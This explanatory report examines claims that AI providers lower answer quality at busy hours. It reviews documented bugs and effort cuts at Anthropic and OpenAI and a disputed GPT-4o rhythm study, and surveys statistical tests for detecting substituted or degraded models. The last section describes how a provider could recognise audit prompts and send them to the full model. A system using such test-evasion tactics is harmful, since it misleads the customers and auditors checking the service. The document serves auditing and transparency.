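No public evidence shows that a major AI provider secretly uses less computing power per answer when its servers are busy, although many heavy users suspect this. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have both made answers worse while trying to make them faster, and one bug at Anthropic appeared only at certain batch sizes. Chance could largely explain the results of the main study that reports daily and weekly cycles in quality.

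### What the companies have denied

OpenAI has been answering such complaints since at least 2023, when it said that the models in its API (the interface other companies' programs use to access a model) do not change without notice. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that this statement did not cover ChatGPT. In a June 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), an OpenAI research manager wrote that the reasoning model o3 had the same weights as before its recent price cut and was not quantised, and that OpenAI would give a changed model a new name in the API.

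Neither statement mentions load. In early 2026, OpenAI staff denied on public forums that the company switches to heavily quantised models under high load or lowers quality by time of day. They said that bugs, slower responses and small numerical differences between batches were possible. They also said that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex change over time, and that the changelog leaves out some small changes.

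Identical model weights do not guarantee identical answers. In April 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied to complaints about Claude 3 that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that he could not see anywhere drift could happen (Willison, 2024). The file may not have changed, but by September 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations, and two of its three bugs that summer came from the software on one of them.

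In its account of those bugs, Anthropic made its broadest denial, that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". This rules out a deliberate decision to lower quality, but not a drop caused by a side effect or a fault, and Anthropic described a fault that depended on batch size in the same document.

Outsiders cannot check these denials directly. Companies have an obvious interest in making them, but they also have a lot to lose if a public, specific denial is shown to be false.

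### Anthropic's bugs in August and September 2025

The first bug began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. These servers were configured for a longer context window of 1 million tokens, which Anthropic was about to launch. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, and the share grew. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

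Once a user's message had gone to a wrong server, their follow-up messages usually went to the same one. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, while many others saw normal performance. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, misrouting never exceeded 0.18%. Two people using the same model in the same week could therefore disagree about whether it had got worse.

The jump followed a configuration change, and Anthropic did not link it to a surge in demand in its account. 31 August was a Sunday, when business use is normally lower. But Anthropic published only the peak, not the hourly figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the share also rose and fell with traffic.

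The second bug had no apparent connection with load. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to the servers that use Google's TPU chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some people who asked a question in English found a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

Of the publicly documented faults, the third bug comes closest to showing that load can change the quality of a commercial model's answers. Before the system picks the next token, it finds the most probable candidates. Anthropic used an approximate method for this because it was faster. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which removed the most probable token from consideration. According to Anthropic,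 this happened only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a compiler bug. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The failures also depended on whether debugging tools were on, which made them hard to study. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it on Opus 3 and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

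Batch sizes follow traffic, so the chance of a bad answer probably varied with load. Anthropic did not publish which batch sizes failed, so it is unclear whether that chance was higher at busy hours. If small batches failed, people who used the service at night would have had worse answers. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's routine evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

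### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users complained again, about Claude Code, and this time Anthropic traced the complaints to changes it had made on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, two of which were meant to reduce delays.

In February, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with reasoning effort set to high. Some users waited so long for it to finish reasoning that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which had done slightly worse in its tests but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could switch back to high, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most stayed on the default. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

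The second change went wrong because of a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made a particular edit. If a user leaves a session idle for over an hour, the server discards its stored copy of the conversation and has to process it all again when the user returns, which can take a lot of computation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, of a 900,000-token conversation.

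On 26 March, Anthropic began removing old reasoning from such sessions to reduce processing. The software was supposed to do this once, when the user returned, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the software also removed the reasoning from the current turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

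The repeated deletions also kept changing the conversation, so the server could not reuse its stored copy. As a result, an optimisation meant to save computation used more of it, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but in a broader set of tests, scores on one fell by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

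None of these changes depended on how busy the servers were. Users on the medium setting got medium effort at any hour, and the deletion bug occurred only after a user's own session had been idle for an hour. According to Anthropic, the API was unaffected.

Some users doubted Anthropic's explanation. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and that latency was "a convenient excuse". The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because processing fewer tokens makes an answer both faster and cheaper. Anthropic said it removed old reasoning to reduce both latency and cost, but it described the cost as one that users bear through their usage limits.

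### Did Anthropic disclose the lower effort?

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune) reported that Anthropic had "quietly made" the change to the default effort, and that many users complained the company had not drawn attention to it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the changelog listed the change. Cherny added that a pop-up in Claude Code had told users about it, and Anthropic later wrote that the pop-up also explained the reasons.

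Both accounts can be true. Anthropic did give notice, so the change was not silent for anyone who read the pop-up. But a person who clicked it away, or who received code that a colleague had produced with the tool, could easily have missed it. Users also can't tell from a notice that effort is now "medium" how much worse the results will be on their own work. According to Nolan, Pro subscribers who used Anthropic's desktop app or its office agent, Cowork, could not change the default in April.

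Anthropic could not have disclosed the deletion bug in advance because it did not know about it, and it needed over a week to find the cause. For those two weeks, affected users experienced a fully silent change, but the length of their breaks triggered it, not server load.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had started reading less code before editing it. Cherny answered that at least part of the analysis probably misread the data, because Anthropic had started hiding some of the model's reasoning without reducing it. InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic later identified. The timing fits less well, because the shift Laurenzo found ran from late February into early March and so began before the first of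 the three changes.

Nolan also reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. OpenAI's revenue chief made the same claim in an internal memo, though OpenAI is a competitor. Anthropic's outages at the time make a shortage plausible, but they do not show that the company responded by lowering quality at peak hours.

### Thinking time at OpenAI

OpenAI also shortened its models' reasoning in early 2026. On 10 January, it reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT at two settings, Light and Standard, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. In the process, it accidentally lowered it at a third setting, Extended, which users choose when they want more thinking. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day.

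OpenAI announced all of this in one release-notes entry dated 4 February. The notes have no entry for 10 January. For 25 days, people who had selected longer thinking got less of it under the same label. As with Claude Code, the change applied at all hours. OpenAI adds that it periodically adjusts default thinking times to balance quality against speed, so more such changes are likely under the same label.

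### What OpenAI found when it investigated Codex

OpenAI had already investigated complaints about Codex, which had increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers spent a week testing possible explanations one by one. They found no single large problem to explain a steady decline.

The engineers did find smaller problems, including one with the hardware. They tested the model on each type of chip that OpenAI used for Codex and saw slightly worse results on some of the older ones, which they then removed. This suggests another way load could affect quality. If a company sends only its overflow traffic to old machines, users will reach those machines mainly at busy hours. But Tibo does not say that OpenAI distributed its traffic this way.

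Another problem was compaction, in which Codex replaces a long conversation with a summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used the feature. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the software that constrains the format of answers also made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

The investigation touched on busy hours only briefly. The team built statistical models to predict how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, using factors that included time of day, hardware, software version and subscription plan. Tibo reports that this analysis gave some support to the hardware finding, but doesn't mention the result for time of day. There may have been no effect, but the team would probably have said so if it had looked hard for one.

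### Does GPT-4o have a daily rhythm?

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested for such cycles directly by sending the same physics question to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The series contains 6,930 answers, with only one gap of about a day.

The question comes from the German Physics Olympiad and asks which of four statements about two batteries and two light bulbs are correct; only one is. The model earned 0.25 for each statement it judged correctly, so scores could range from 0 to 1. The average was 0.632, with no upward or downward trend over the three months.

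Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten scores and ran a Fourier analysis, which splits a series into waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. They compared the results with 1,000 randomly shuffled copies of the data and found six waves that were stronger than chance would usually produce. Together, these waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance and moved the score by up to 0.139 between peak and trough.

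Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the cause may be providers saving computation at busy times, for example by shortening prompts or using quantised models. They add that their data do not establish this.

A calculation from the published numbers suggests that the significant waves may be due to chance. The analysis covered about 88 frequencies and counted a wave as significant if it was stronger than 95% of the shuffled copies at its own frequency. With no correction for testing so many frequencies, pure noise would produce about 88 × 0.05 = 4.4 significant waves on average, and six or more in roughly one such analysis in four.

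The size of the reported rhythm is harder to defend. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, mostly because the model samples a new answer each time. Averages of ten such scores therefore vary by chance, with a variance of

0.26² / 10 = 0.0068.

The variance that the averages actually had follows from the published table. The power of the six waves adds up to 0.00139, and if this is 20.3% of the total, the total is

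0.00139 / 0.203 = 0.0069.

Sampling noise alone would therefore produce almost exactly the amount of variation seen in the data. A real rhythm that made up a fifth of the variance would have added to that noise and pushed the total variance above 0.008. A much weaker rhythm could still be present, since a variance estimated from about 700 averages has a standard error of around 5%.

Six waves can add up to 20% in pure noise because the analysis selects the strongest ones. With the method's standard normalisation, noise gives each frequency an average power of 3 × 0.0068 / 175, or about 0.000116, where 175 is the number of time points in each segment analysed. About one frequency in twenty exceeds 1.8 times that average by chance. The table compares the six waves with this average and with the nearest period that a daily rhythm would produce if it changed over a week.

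| Period found | Power | Multiple of the noise average | Nearest predicted period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.000251 | 2.2 | 7 days |
| 5.5 days | 0.000210 | 1.8 | 7 days |
| 30.9 hours | 0.000224 | 1.9 | 28.0 hours |
| 21.0 hours | 0.000271 | 2.3 | 21.0 hours |
| 9.6 hours | 0.000229 | 2.0 | 8.4 hours |
| 8.6 hours | 0.000207 | 1.8 | 8.4 hours |

The periods do not fit a busy-hour effect either. A dip in quality every afternoon should produce a strong 24-hour wave, and none stood out. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that the daily rhythm changes over the week, which moves some of its power to waves of 21.0 and 28.0 hours. But those two waves can be stronger than the 24-hour one only if the daily pattern reverses at some point in the week, so that the bad hours on some days are the good hours on others. Servers that are busy every working afternoon would not cause such a reversal.

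The 9.6-hour wave fits worst. Tschisgale and Wulff relate it to a predicted 9.2-hour wave, which they derive by shifting a 12-hour cycle by one cycle per week. But their formula gives 2 ± 1/7 cycles per day, or periods of 11.2 and 12.9 hours.

None of this proves that GPT-4o's quality was constant. The study covers one question and one model, and as the paper acknowledges, the results are noisy with only ten answers at a time. A better design could detect a smaller effect.

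### The hour of day in a larger audit

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) has much broader data, although it did not set out to study load. The Stanford team tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. They sent every question five times through the API and five times through the public website.

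In a side check of 50,173 timestamped answers, the hour of day explained at most an extra 0.11% of the variance in whether answers were right for any model, after accounting for the question and the route it took. The day of the week explained at most an extra 0.04%.

For right-or-wrong answers, even these small shares of variance can reflect a noticeable difference in accuracy. For a model that is right about 84% of the time, 0.11% of the variance corresponds to a gap of about 2.4 percentage points between the better half of the hours and the worse half. Some or all of that gap will be chance, because 24 hourly averages always fit random variation a little. The model with the highest figure had 6,818 answers. With that many, the hourly averages would explain about 0.3% of the variance left over by the other factors even if the hour made no difference.

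The audit therefore found no sign of an hourly pattern. It is also evidence against swings as large as the 14 points that Tschisgale and Wulff describe, at least for these newer models, but it could easily have missed a dip of one or two points.

The timing check could also have missed short episodes. Wang and colleagues did not measure how busy the providers were, and they limited their own traffic to 150 questions every three hours. They stopped for two hours whenever a provider limited their requests. If a website took more than ten minutes to finish an answer, their software asked the question again in a new conversation. These precautions are sensible for comparing websites and APIs, but they may have excluded some of the moments when a service was under most strain. The team describes its timing check as descriptive and does not claim to have ruled out differences in how the providers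 ran the models.

### The gap between the API and the chatbot

The audit's main result was that answers through the API scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher than answers through the website. All seven systems did worse on the website, where repeated answers also agreed slightly less often.

The size of the gap varied a lot. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided siding with whoever was telling the story in 73% of cases through the API and 44% on the website. The website did better in a few cases, such as GPT-5.3 Instant on a test of social bias.

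Time of day cannot explain this, because Wang and colleagues submitted each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other. They also tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API. When they added publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden system prompts, the API's answers became about as inconsistent as the websites', but the gap in accuracy stayed almost the same. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect, and changing the reasoning settings had a significant effect in only one of eight tests.

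Outsiders cannot test the remaining explanations. The websites might use slightly different versions of the models, or run them on separate servers with their own batching and load. With separate servers, a website could be under stress while the API was not. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility but did not examine it.

The gap also makes the denials less useful to ordinary users. OpenAI's firmest promises concern the API, and Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in 2026 did not affect the API. A provider can keep a promise about its API and still give people on its website weaker answers. Most researchers test the API because it is easier to automate, so their results may be weak evidence about the service most people use.

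### Lasting cuts and busy-hour cuts

A reduction that starts on a certain date appears in the data as a step, while one that returns every afternoon appears as a repeated dip, though the two can feel alike to users. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted to several steps, with dates, and gave speed as the reason for most of the deliberate ones. Nobody has published convincing data showing a repeated dip at either company.

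A company short of computing capacity at peak hours can lower quality during those hours, or it can choose a default that uses less computing, enough to keep the peak manageable, and leave it in place all day. The second option is simpler to run and easier to defend in public. A test that compares the afternoon with the night would miss it, because night-time users would get the same default. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that peak load was behind its changes to reasoning effort. Slow answers would be reason enough, since a model that spends several minutes reasoning is slow even on an idle server.

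Some products openly switch models because of load, as Claude Code does with its fallbacks. The narrower claim that a model's own provider secretly gives worse answers under the same name when demand is high is unproven.

The evidence against the claim that commercial AI services get worse at busy hours is mostly the companies' own statements and one secondary check in an audit of three providers. It does not cover the many smaller companies that host open-weight models, which have the same reasons to save computation and receive far less scrutiny. Even at the three large providers, a dip of a percentage point or two at the busiest hours would be too small to detect in any of the published data.

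## How can an outside user detect a change caused by load?

An outside user can collect answers to the same prompts at quiet and busy times, then use a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Several published tests can do this for less than a dollar. But researchers designed them to detect substituted or updated models, and if answers differ between night and afternoon, that does not by itself show that load caused the difference.

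### Why benchmark scores are a weak test

The simplest test is to run a benchmark at both times and compare the scores. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% when the service is quiet to 77% when it is busy. For an 80% chance of detecting this fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.80 · 0.20 + 0.77 · 0.23) / 0.03²

answers in each condition, or about 2,900. The first factor comes from the two error rates, the second is the random variation in right and wrong answers, and the divisor is the square of the difference.

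The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a small effect takes a very large sample. If the service degrades only a tenth of its busy-hour requests, the average falls by 0.3 points instead of 3, and the tester needs about 280,000 answers in each condition.

The formula assumes independent answers, such as a new question each time. Asking the same questions in both conditions is more efficient. Suppose a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. If the whole 3-point fall occurs on those 20, about 830 answers are enough. If the tester drops the 80 questions whose results never vary, accuracy on the other 20 falls from 50% to 35%, and about 170 answers are enough. Some of the better tests also look for prompts on which the model's answers vary.

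Benchmarks also miss changes that alter answers without lowering the average score. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared models with their 8-bit versions. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2% compared with 29.6%. Classifiers trained to tell the two versions' text apart did no better than chance.

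### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, were the first to treat the checking of language model services as a two-sample problem. Their test gives both sides the same 25 prompts, which are short passages from Wikipedia, and collects about ten continuations of each. For any two continuations of the same passage, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

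MMD = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 · similarity between A and B,

where each term is an average over pairs. Suppose two quiet-hour answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two busy-hour answers also match at 12, but one of each matches at only 10. The result is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4, while two sets from the same distribution would give a value near 0. To find out whether 4 could be luck, the tester shuffles the labels "quiet" and "busy" many times and recalculates. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least 4.

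Users can run the test without knowing which answers are right. In simulations, its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, and 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed.

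Gao and colleagues, who did not study load, point out that the reference sample can come from the same service at an earlier time. A user can therefore compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, even if its weights are secret.

The test is weak when only some answers change. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit versions, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is how often it does so when nothing has changed. Load would probably produce this kind of mixture, since a provider has to degrade only the requests that exceed its capacity.

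A user who can run the same open-weight model locally can learn more from each paid request. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 prompts to the service once each and have the local copy answer each prompt 100 times. They score every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its words come. They then find where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the models are the same, the 100 ranks spread evenly over that scale. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

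ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²,

where n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest rank.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's detection rate over all shares of substituted answers, from none to all. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three models, compared with 21% to 63% for the MMD test. For 8-bit versions, it was only 5% to 13%, so both tests would probably miss a provider's switch to 8 bits at busy hours.

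Tests can also flag trivial differences. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the flag rate fell to 21%. Comparing busy and quiet hours on the same service avoids this problem because a constant quirk affects both sets of answers equally.

### Watching a single token

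Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. These contain much more information than the one token the system picks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and repeat this ten times in each of two periods. For every candidate token, they take the average log-probability in each period. The test statistic is the average gap:

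S = (1/k) Σ |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|,

where k is the number of candidate tokens. Shuffling the requests between the periods gives a p-value, as in the MMD test.

The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. In tests on altered copies of five open models, S was higher for an altered copy than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the MMD test. The main limit is that the method needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

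Chauvin and colleagues used the method to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI. Their analysis would have missed most busy-hour effects because it compared 24 hourly readings with the next 24. Each window covered a full day, so a dip every afternoon would have affected both equally. Sorting the same readings by hour of day would test for these effects directly.

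*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, B3IT, that works without log-probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost tied. To find them, B3IT sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. A slight change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token comes back every time. To check for a change, B3IT sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the results with 50 earlier answers per prompt. In tests on nine open models, B3IT scored an altered copy higher than an unaltered one 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the MMD test at the same cost.

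B3IT found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate run, it monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which a newer Mistral model replaced a 7-billion-parameter one half its size. But this run sampled only once a day and counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it could not have found a change that appears only during busy hours.

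B3IT is too sensitive when used to compare busy and quiet hours. It tests near-ties, where batch size alone can change a token through rounding, and Chauvin and colleagues think this noise is one reason border inputs are so common. The test could therefore find a real difference between noon and midnight that doesn't make answers worse. A tester would still have to score longer answers to find out whether quality had fallen.

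One-token tests can also miss harmful changes. A one-letter prompt leaves nothing for KV cache eviction to remove, and the first token of an answer does not show whether the model later cut its reasoning short. Chauvin and colleagues mention that a provider could shorten answers at peak demand without changing the first token.

### Detecting partial substitution

If a share ε of answers comes from a substitute model, the distance between the mixture and the original distribution is only ε times the distance between the two models' distributions. The number of answers a user needs to detect the substitution usually grows with 1/ε², as in the benchmark example. It can grow more slowly, with 1/ε, if the substitute often gives answers that the original almost never gives.

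In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask models for random digits or coin tosses and look for answers that reveal a substitute, because each model's answers are biased in their own way. Suppose half of a substitute's answers are ones the original model never gives. If a tenth of the traffic goes to the substitute, each answer has a 5% chance of revealing it, and 32 requests give an 80% chance of seeing at least one such answer.

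In practice the original also gives some telltale answers. Their system, IRIS, measures both rates beforehand and estimates the substitute's share as

ε = (f − a) / (q − a),

where f is the rate of telltale answers in the test, a is the original's rate and q is the substitute's. If a is 2%, q is 60% and the test finds 19.4%, the substitute's share is 30%.

IRIS mixed real answers from 17 commercial and open models to imitate a service that substitutes another model 30% of the time. With 80 requests, it detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. This average excludes the fifth of model pairs that were too similar to tell apart, most of which were close relatives. If a provider moves its overflow traffic to a smaller model of the same family, the two models would often be one of these excluded pairs.

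*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler prompts. (A relay is a reseller that passes requests on to other companies' models.) Each prompt asks the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, and the test poses five such questions 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the counts with those from a trusted source. If a model picks blue 30 times out of 50 in one set and 18 times in the other, the p-value is about 0.016. A formula then combines the five p-values so that one strong result can outweigh several weak ones, while adjusting for the number of questions. If the other four p-values were 0.5, the combined value would be about 0.08, which is too weak to raise an alarm.

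If a relay says that it switches to a particular fallback model when overloaded, Miao and colleagues' method can estimate what share of the answers came from that model. In simulations where the true share was 50%, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. Separate estimates for busy and quiet hours would show whether the relay uses the fallback more when demand is high.

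However, a change in settings can look like a change of model. When Miao and colleagues made large changes to the instructions given to GPT-6 Sol, the test raised an alarm every time, even though the model was the same. A user therefore cannot tell from an alarm whether the provider switched models or only edited a hidden prompt.

### Testing for reduced reasoning

IRIS deliberately leaves out reasoning effort. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests whether a relay respects the effort setting by sending it the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the level the customer pays for and once at a lower level. The higher-effort answer should be better more often if the relay respects the setting, but either answer is equally likely to be better if the relay secretly reduces the higher level to the lower one.

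The SWAP method scores the evidence like a series of bets. The tester starts with 1 unit and stakes part of the total on the high-effort answer in each pair. With a stake of one half, a win multiplies the total by 1.5, a loss halves it and a tie leaves it unchanged, so eight wins in a row give 25.6. If the relay treats both requests alike, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The tester can therefore check the result after every pair and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Doing this would invalidate an ordinary significance test. The 2026 paper *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* uses the same kind of evidence to monitor services continuously.

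SWAP could confirm the effort setting on 20 of 27 models. Six of seven commercial relays failed the test on at least one model. Some relays had lowered the effort and others had raised it, which increases the bill for customers who pay per token.

A tester could run SWAP at busy and quiet hours to see whether the advantage of high effort shrinks under load. The test would take many days because the advantage also varies between dates. For one model with fixed settings, it ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points on four dates.

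The table compares what the tests need. The yearly costs are for hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Test | Access needed | Answers per test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Text | 200 to 250 from each side | Under $1 per audit |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and a local copy of the model | 100, plus 10,000 local ones | Not given |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10 single tokens from each side | $0.14 a year |
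| B3IT | Text at temperature zero | 15 single tokens | $2.20 a year |
| IRIS | Text and a trusted reference | 80 in the main test | Not given |
| Finite-choice questions (Miao and colleagues) | Text and a trusted reference | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |
| SWAP | Text and an effort setting | 14 or more | $0.001 or more per audit |

### From a difference to a cause

Even a clear difference in behaviour between busy and quiet hours can have causes other than load. Engineers tend to release updates during working hours, and a provider may send daytime traffic to another region with different chips. An outside user cannot control the load on a commercial service, only when they send requests, so the study has to be designed to rule out these other causes.

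The tester should use a fixed model snapshot and keep the account, region, price tier and settings the same. They should either repeat the same prompts or draw them at random from one fixed pool. They should record every response, along with any field that names the model or service tier.

The timing of samples matters because demand changes over months as well as hours. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a service whose daily requests rose until late summer and autumn 2025 and then declined, and also followed a weekly cycle. If a tester compared answers from quiet periods in May with answers from busy periods in September, load would be only one of many differences between them. It is better to sample busy and quiet periods on the same days, at random times, for several weeks.

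The busy hours may be hard to guess. Li and colleagues found a mid-afternoon peak, Beijing time, on one Chinese platform. Tschisgale and Wulff note that users in different time zones can shift or flatten a global provider's peak. A tester without better information can spread requests over all 24 hours, then identify the busy periods using a rule set before the test.

Several weeks are also necessary for statistical reasons. Answers that the tester collects within a few minutes share the same servers and conditions, so they are not fully independent. With m answers per session and a correlation ρ between them, the required number rises by a factor of

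1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 answers per session and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 3. The 2,900 answers from the first example become about 8,700, or 87 sessions in each condition. At two busy and two quiet sessions a day, this takes a little over six weeks. Because answers within a session are correlated, a shuffling test should shuffle whole sessions rather than single answers.

A self-hosted control helps catch errors in the test. The tester runs an open-weight model on private hardware under constant load and sends it the same prompts at the same times. If the control also gets worse in the afternoon, the cause is in the test, perhaps in a grading model that runs on a busy commercial service. If the service under test offers the same open-weight model, the tester can also vary the load on the private copy to measure how much difference rounding alone makes.

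The tester also has to correct for the number of comparisons. Checking each hour of the day for five models on two measures takes 240 tests, and about 12 of them would cross the 5% threshold by chance even if nothing had changed. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.02%. Choosing one main comparison in advance loses less statistical power. The GPT-4o study examined 88 frequencies, which makes it easy for chance variation to look like a rhythm.

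Testers should therefore publish their plan before sending the first request. It should state the main measure, the number of sessions, what counts as "busy" and how failed requests will be handled. Discarding failed requests can exclude the busiest moments, as may have happened in the Stanford audit. IRIS does part of this planning by fixing its thresholds and number of requests before it contacts the service under test.

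Holidays and outages can help users separate the effects of load from those of the time of day. If answers are worse at three in the afternoon on working days but normal at the same time on public holidays, load is a better explanation than the hour. A drop in quality during an unexpected surge at night would be stronger evidence. Neither pattern would show whether the change was deliberate.

### What response time can reveal

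Response time is the most convenient sign of load, and a tester can record it with every request. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the same task on five days, including a weekend. The service responded faster at the weekend, presumably because it was less busy, while the average results stayed about the same.

A user can split response time into two parts, the time to the first token and the time taken by later tokens. The first part includes the wait in the queue and the processing of the prompt. The speed of later tokens depends partly on how many requests share the hardware. Total time is a poor measure of load because it also depends on the answer. Hard questions can make a model reason for longer, so slow answers may look worse for reasons unrelated to load.

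Response time can also fail completely as a sign of load, because providers degrade answers to keep responses fast. In the earlier queueing example, the smaller model was faster under heavy load than the large one was under moderate load. If the provider switched to the smaller model at peak hours, the fastest answers would come at the busiest time. A tester who assumed that slow responses came from busy periods would put the degraded answers in the low-load group and might conclude that load improves quality.

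A tester should use response time together with other signs, such as the time of day, the number of rate-limit errors and the provider's status page. A flat response time does not show that the load was constant. A relay can also delay its answers deliberately, as Zhang and colleagues showed by building one that lowered the reasoning effort but matched the response times of an honest service. SWAP still detected the change because it uses only the answers.

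### How a provider could recognise the test

A provider that wanted to hide a change could send suspected test prompts to the full model and everything else to a cheaper one. Benchmark questions are easy to recognise because they are public. A customer who sends the letter "x" every hour or asks for a random digit 80 times also stands out. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could match incoming prompts against known tests and return stored answers, including the right log-probabilities.

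A provider can also make tests harder without intending to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API. This ended the cheapest form of log-probability tracking on OpenRouter. Chauvin and colleagues report the change but give no reason for it.

Some tests are harder for a provider to recognise. Zhu and colleagues take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and send each one only once. SWAP generates new puzzles of the same type for every pair, so stored answers are useless, but a provider could still recognise the type of puzzle. Zhu and colleagues have not tried their test against an opponent who knows how it works. Zhang and colleagues mention that researchers have fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

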